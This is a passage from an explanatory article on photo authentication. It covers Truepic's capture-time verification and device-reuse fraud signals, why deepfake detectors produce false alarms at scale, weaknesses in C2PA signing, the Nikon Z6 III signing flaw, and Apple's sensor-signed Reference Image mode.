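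The network's signals include jailbroken phones, falsified times and locations, several phones in one inspection, and one phone in many inspections. Customers can also flag behavior, such as trying to photograph a screen or deleting an unusual number of photos. To show what separate checks can miss, Truepic described a fraudster who took out 70 loans worth $13 million on a property valued at less than $1 million, using the same phone for every application.

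Shared warnings can expose a fraud even when every photo is genuine. In the case study, someone used one phone to make more than 400 false retail and return claims under changing names and addresses. Some of the photos were of screens, but others were authentic pictures taken from the same spot, which would have passed signature checks and recapture tests. Truepic counted more than 2,000 fraudulent claims by at least eight rings and estimated that its customer, an unnamed manufacturer, had avoided losses of more than $1 million, or roughly $500 a claim. Truepic wrote that the network had found the phones "over several months" but had been running for only two months, so the analysis probably drew on older data.

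Repeated use of a phone is weak evidence by itself. In a sample of 350,000 devices from 2025, Truepic found that about 16% had been used in more than one inspection. Of those, 18% had sent material to more than one customer, or about 3% of the whole sample. Many of the repeats had innocent explanations, such as builders documenting several projects with the same phone. A flag is tied to the phone rather than its owner, so someone who buys a flagged phone secondhand could come under suspicion. Truepic's descriptions of the network don't explain how that person could challenge the flag.

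## The argument that capture beats detection, and how it has held up

Truepic has long argued that it is easier to prove a photo real when someone takes it than to expose a fake afterwards. Its opinion of detection has changed several times. When it bought Fourandsix in 2018, McGregor wrote that both approaches would be important. Tech Brew's *Anti-deepfake company Truepic authenticates images, rather than detecting fakes* reports that by September 2021 he was telling Axios that detecting manipulated media after capture was "not a viable path forward" because it couldn't scale.

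Truepic softened this position in March 2024, when its *How Can We Tell What is Real Online?* (2024) described provenance and detection as "better together". Detection would help with files that had no provenance data, or had been stripped of it, until provenance became more common. By then the image generator DALL·E 3 was attaching Content Credentials to its pictures, so Truepic was also promoting provenance as a way to label AI images.

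Mounir Ibrahim, Truepic's chief communications officer, made a narrower case that October in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* (Ibrahim, 2026). He argued that AI systems should work from authenticated images when they make or influence important decisions, such as whether to pay an insurance claim. He acknowledged that authentication was "not a silver bullet", but doubted that AI would become good enough at spotting deception. He cited a Verisk survey in which 99% of insurers had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents and only 32% felt very confident about detecting deepfakes. The survey didn't measure how well their detectors worked. Still, this is the easiest version of Truepic's argument to defend, because an insurer can insist on sealed photos.

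The acquisition doesn't seem to have changed the argument for long, since Truepic was dismissing forensics less than three years later. Its statements followed what it was selling more closely than any new evidence about detectors. The deal did give Truepic a respected forensic expert, Farid, as an adviser, but he had endorsed capture-time checks before the sale, and he never went as far as McGregor did in 2021.

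### What Farid has argued

Farid told MIT Technology Review in November 2018 that capture-time checks were particularly promising. People were uploading two billion photos a day, and he thought the checks could help verify images at that scale. But he said they were "not bulletproof", and one drawback was that people had to use a special app instead of their phone's camera. He expected this to be fixable, because a handful of phone cameras took most of the pictures online. If their makers built in the technology, he thought, "you'd have a pretty good solution".

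Farid made the argument more pointedly in his September 2019 testimony to the House science committee, at a time when Truepic was paying him. He wrote that no existing technology could detect the many kinds of deepfake quickly and accurately enough to work across the internet. Far more researchers were working on making fakes than on detecting them, and Facebook alone received about a billion uploads a day. Controlled capture, he wrote, was already available and could "operate at internet-scale".

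Even so, he recommended developing both technologies. His first request to Congress was that funding agencies support detection at least as generously as the graphics and vision research that made fakes possible. He also warned that forensic tools would be useless unless the large platforms cooperated.

Farid was right about "internet-scale" in one sense, because checking a signature takes so little computation that a platform could do it for every upload. But the check is useful only if the photo has a signature, and in 2019 almost none did. In a later article for the Content Authenticity Initiative, *Passive versus active photo forensics in the age of AI*, Farid wrote that methods that act at the point of creation could efficiently scan billions of daily uploads, but they needed special hardware or software at that point and support from platforms and browsers. Analyzing shadows and reflections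 worked on a much wider range of pictures but sometimes needed a person to mark matching points, which ruled it out at that scale.

In 2026 Farid has spoken mostly about detection, often gloomily. "I feel like I'm going blind," he told the New York Times in June, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026). He remained confident in his analyses, but they took time, and within 20 minutes of a fake's appearance "the whole ballgame's basically over". When a student at one of his lectures remarked that making deepfakes was cheap and reliable while detecting them was costly and difficult, Farid agreed, according to a passage of the Times profile that the UCLA Faculty Association (2026) reproduced. The reporter added that Farid still believed there were solutions. In July, Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported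 him saying that deepfakes were now evading tools he had created.

Farid gave his fullest recent account of forensics in an as-told-to essay for Business Insider, *I've studied deepfakes for more than 25 years* (2026). He said his team could tell whether a file was fake, given computational tools and a little time. AI generators don't model physics, so shadows and geometry can still be subtly wrong, and finding one such error is nearly enough to show that an image is fake. Authenticating a real picture is "much harder", because finding no errors doesn't prove that it is real.

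That strongly supports Truepic's position, and it comes from someone whose main known business is now detection. It also explains why Izitru tried to confirm camera originals instead of looking for fakes. Farid doesn't seem to have withdrawn his support for capture-time methods, but he hasn't said much about them recently.

### Probabilities and seals

Truepic's 2024 article gives the argument in its fullest form:

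1. A detector gives a probability. If it reports an 80% chance that AI made an image, the viewer still has to decide whether that is enough.
2. Generators keep improving and attract far more investment than detectors, so detectors will find it increasingly hard to keep up.
3. Across billions of images, even a small error rate produces a huge number of mistakes.
4. A cryptographic signature gives a definite answer about whether a file has changed since someone sealed it.

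The signature does provide certainty, but on a narrower question than the one the detector tries to answer. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026) points out that valid provenance data doesn't prove that the content is true. Whether to trust the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. Truepic also has to judge whether the camera was pointing at a screen, and that judgment is a probability, like the detector's estimate.

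Controlled capture still relies on probabilities, but it allows a better-informed estimate. The app can use the phone's focus distance and motion sensors, while an analyst who receives the file later may have only the pixels. Truepic gives the example of a user who sets a phone's clock to the wrong date and takes an ordinary photo, which it claims detection systems will never catch. "Never" is too strong, since the weather or the shadows might show that the date is wrong, but nothing in the pixels would be fake.

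To illustrate the third step, Truepic imagined a detector that is right 99% of the time. People generated about 15 billion AI images in 2023, so the detector would miss 150 million. That figure includes harmless illustrations and assumes that somebody runs all 15 billion images through the detector. It also leaves out the 14.85 billion that the detector would catch. By comparison, Truepic's customers had captured "tens of millions" of images with verified provenance, which is less than 5% of one day's uploads at the 2018 rate.

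In another respect, the calculation understates detectors' errors, because it counts only missed fakes. With two billion uploads a day, nearly all of them genuine, a detector that is wrong about 1% of real photos would wrongly flag roughly 20 million of them every day, or about 7 billion a year.

### How many alarms are false

The rarer fakes are, the larger the share of a detector's alarms that are false. Suppose 1 image in 100 is fake and a detector is right 99% of the time about both fakes and real photos. Out of 100,000 images, 1,000 are fake, and the detector flags 990 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,000 real photos, which is another 990, so half of its alarms are false.

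The same detector gives very different results on other collections of 100,000 images:

| Share that is fake | Fakes flagged | Real photos flagged | False share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 500 | 1% |

The last row may be plausible. Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). This is one expert's estimate and covers only widely viewed content, so a detector could work well on viral posts and badly on family albums. A detector also works better on pictures that somebody already has reason to doubt, like those reporters send to Farid.

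An operator can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more fakes. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid said keeping false alarms low was the hardest part of the work. If a tool keeps calling real people fake, he said, users will ignore it, "like car alarms on the street". He expected reliable checks on live video calls to come before reliable checks on files, because a forger has to produce a live fake in real time but can spend all day perfecting a file.

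The same arithmetic applies to insurers that use controlled capture. If very few claimants photograph a screen, even an accurate test for screens could flag more honest customers than dishonest ones. Truepic hasn't published the error rates needed to work out whether this happens.

Detectors also tend to do much worse outside the laboratory than Truepic's hypothetical 99%. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark published in 2025, consists of real and fake media that circulated online in 2024, including 1,975 images. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake, open-source image detectors scored 45% lower than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. The benchmark's fakes are now two years old, and both generators and detectors have changed since.

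### Real photos without a seal

Most real photos have no seal, so a missing seal doesn't indicate whether a picture is fake. Truepic acknowledged this in 2024, when it called the need for wide adoption the most significant drawback of provenance. Its answer was to use detection until adoption spread. But provenance may never cover every picture, because, as Ibrahim noted, people can make fakes with AI models that leave no marker.

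Partial adoption could make things worse for honest photographers. Young and colleagues warn that as signed photos become familiar, viewers may grow suspicious of photos without provenance. A bystander who records a human rights abuse on an ordinary phone would then be easier to dismiss. Farid had worried in 2018 about powerful people calling real pictures fake, and wider use of signed photos could give them another excuse. Young and colleagues recommend better public education and more research on how to display provenance. These may help, but the bystander's photo would still lack provenance.

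Platforms can also strip the signed data from a photo when someone uploads it. Fourandsix had a similar problem when social networks re-saved files and erased their JPEG signatures. One remedy is an invisible watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels, that points to a stored copy of the signed record. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results that signed data, watermarks and fingerprints could give after various errors and attacks. Only 20 allowed high confidence, and in all of them either the signed data was intact or the watermark led to a stored record whose hash matched the file.

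A resized copy would presumably fail that last test. The watermark could still lead a viewer to the record of the original, but it couldn't confirm that the copy was unaltered. Skilled attackers can also remove watermarks. Young and colleagues conclude that no foolproof method exists. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and its venture fund invested in Truepic, so the company had little commercial reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

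California's AI Transparency Act may help stop platforms from stripping provenance data. Young and colleagues report that, from January 2027, it will require large platforms to look for provenance data that follows a recognized standard, keep it where technically feasible, and show it to users. Companies that make cameras and phones for sale in the state will have to offer buyers the option of adding such data on devices produced from 2028. But Young and colleagues warn that the law's wording could also lead platforms to display EXIF metadata, which is easily edited.

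### Valid signatures on misleading pictures

In one of Young and colleagues' test cases, a forger with a stolen signing certificate takes a screen capture of an AI image, signs it, and adds a claim that it came from a camera. Software that checks the signature would catch the fraud only if someone had already discovered and reported the theft.

Cameras are harder to protect than data centers, where a company controls the machines that hold the keys. A camera's owner has physical access to it and may be the attacker. Young and colleagues therefore conclude that a conventional offline camera can't support high-confidence results. It needs a secure enclave, an isolated part of the hardware that protects keys and signing.

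In September 2025, Adam Horshack, a Nikon user, found that the company's Z6 III would sign a picture it hadn't taken. The camera's multiple-exposure mode accepted an unsigned image from the memory card as a starting point, and the camera then signed the result. The camera's software had let the wrong picture reach the signing step, though no one had stolen a key and the cryptography had worked as intended. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates it had issued. This stopped viewers from relying on the forgeries, but it could also cast doubt on genuine photos signed with the same certificates.

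An attacker can also use accurate provenance data to discredit a real photograph. In another of Young and colleagues' cases, someone uses AI to make a trivial edit to a real news photograph, and the editing tool correctly records that AI modified it. If a website reduces this record to an "AI" label, viewers may dismiss the whole event. Showing the original and marking the edited area would let them see how little had changed.

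### Apple's Reference Image

In September 2026, Apple (2026) announced Reference Image, a camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max that signs image data in the sensor. Most of Truepic's checks run in an app, so Apple can sign an image earlier than Truepic can.

Sam Gregory, who works at the human rights group WITNESS, explains how the feature works in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). He has helped develop capture apps and guidance for C2PA, and Apple briefed him before the launch. Each sensor creates its own secret key in the factory and never releases it. In Reference mode the sensor signs the raw data before any software can process it, and the phone's security chip signs details such as the zoom and exposure. The phone stores the result as a "digital negative".

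If the user chooses to develop the negative, the phone sends it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. The servers check the signatures, process the picture only enough to make it viewable, and sign it for Apple. Viewers can then compare this reference image with the version the photographer edited.

Apple also guarantees that the user took the photo between two signed time stamps. The phone fetches one about every 15 minutes and another after the photo, according to passages from Apple's technical paper quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). Apple can revoke a single photo or every photo from a compromised sensor, so one compromised phone needn't discredit the others.

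In that paper, Apple (2026) criticizes systems based on C2PA because they attach provenance data after capture and because a viewer can't tell if someone has compromised a later step in the editing chain. Apple also objects that these systems can tie a picture to a device or person, which could endanger a photographer under a repressive government. WITNESS has published a report on the surveillance risks of Content Credentials, and the World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA is built to produce machine-readable data about content and its creators that any compatible system can collect.

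Apple puts the same company signature on every reference image and leaves out location. This protects photographers better, but Truepic is more useful to an insurer who needs to know where a car was. Photographers also have to trust Apple. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a serious vulnerability in that cloud, Private Cloud Compute, that earned its finder $150,000. The vulnerability predates the launch of Reference Image, but the feature relies on the same service.

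The developers also raised the problem of photographing a screen. Apple uses a private AI model to check whether the raw data looks like the output of its sensors, but a photo of a monitor would come from a real sensor too. Gregory notes that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether the model checks for screens, as capture apps have done for some time. Truepic may therefore still have an advantage in detecting photographed screens, the part of controlled capture that depends most on forensic skill.

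Detection companies have also been adopting provenance methods. In May 2025 GetReal, Farid's company, announced that it would add a reader for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark for AI content, to its verification products. Apple plans to support SynthID too.

McGregor estimated in 2018 that phone makers and social platforms would take about ten years, or until around the end of 2028, to adopt controlled capture. His estimate looks roughly right for phones. Google's Pixel 10 supports C2PA, as do cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon, and Apple has now built its own system. But Apple's system is optional and limited to phones that start at $1,199. At launch it wasn't available in China, and people in the European Union could view reference images but not capture them.

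A software update can't add a secure sensor to an older phone. The latest C2PA rules let certificates show how secure a device is, so less secure phones could still sign photos with a lower level of assurance, provided that websites explain the difference. Phone makers may well meet McGregor's date for offering the technology, but most new photos probably won't have a seal until much later, because people keep their phones for years and many will never turn the feature on.
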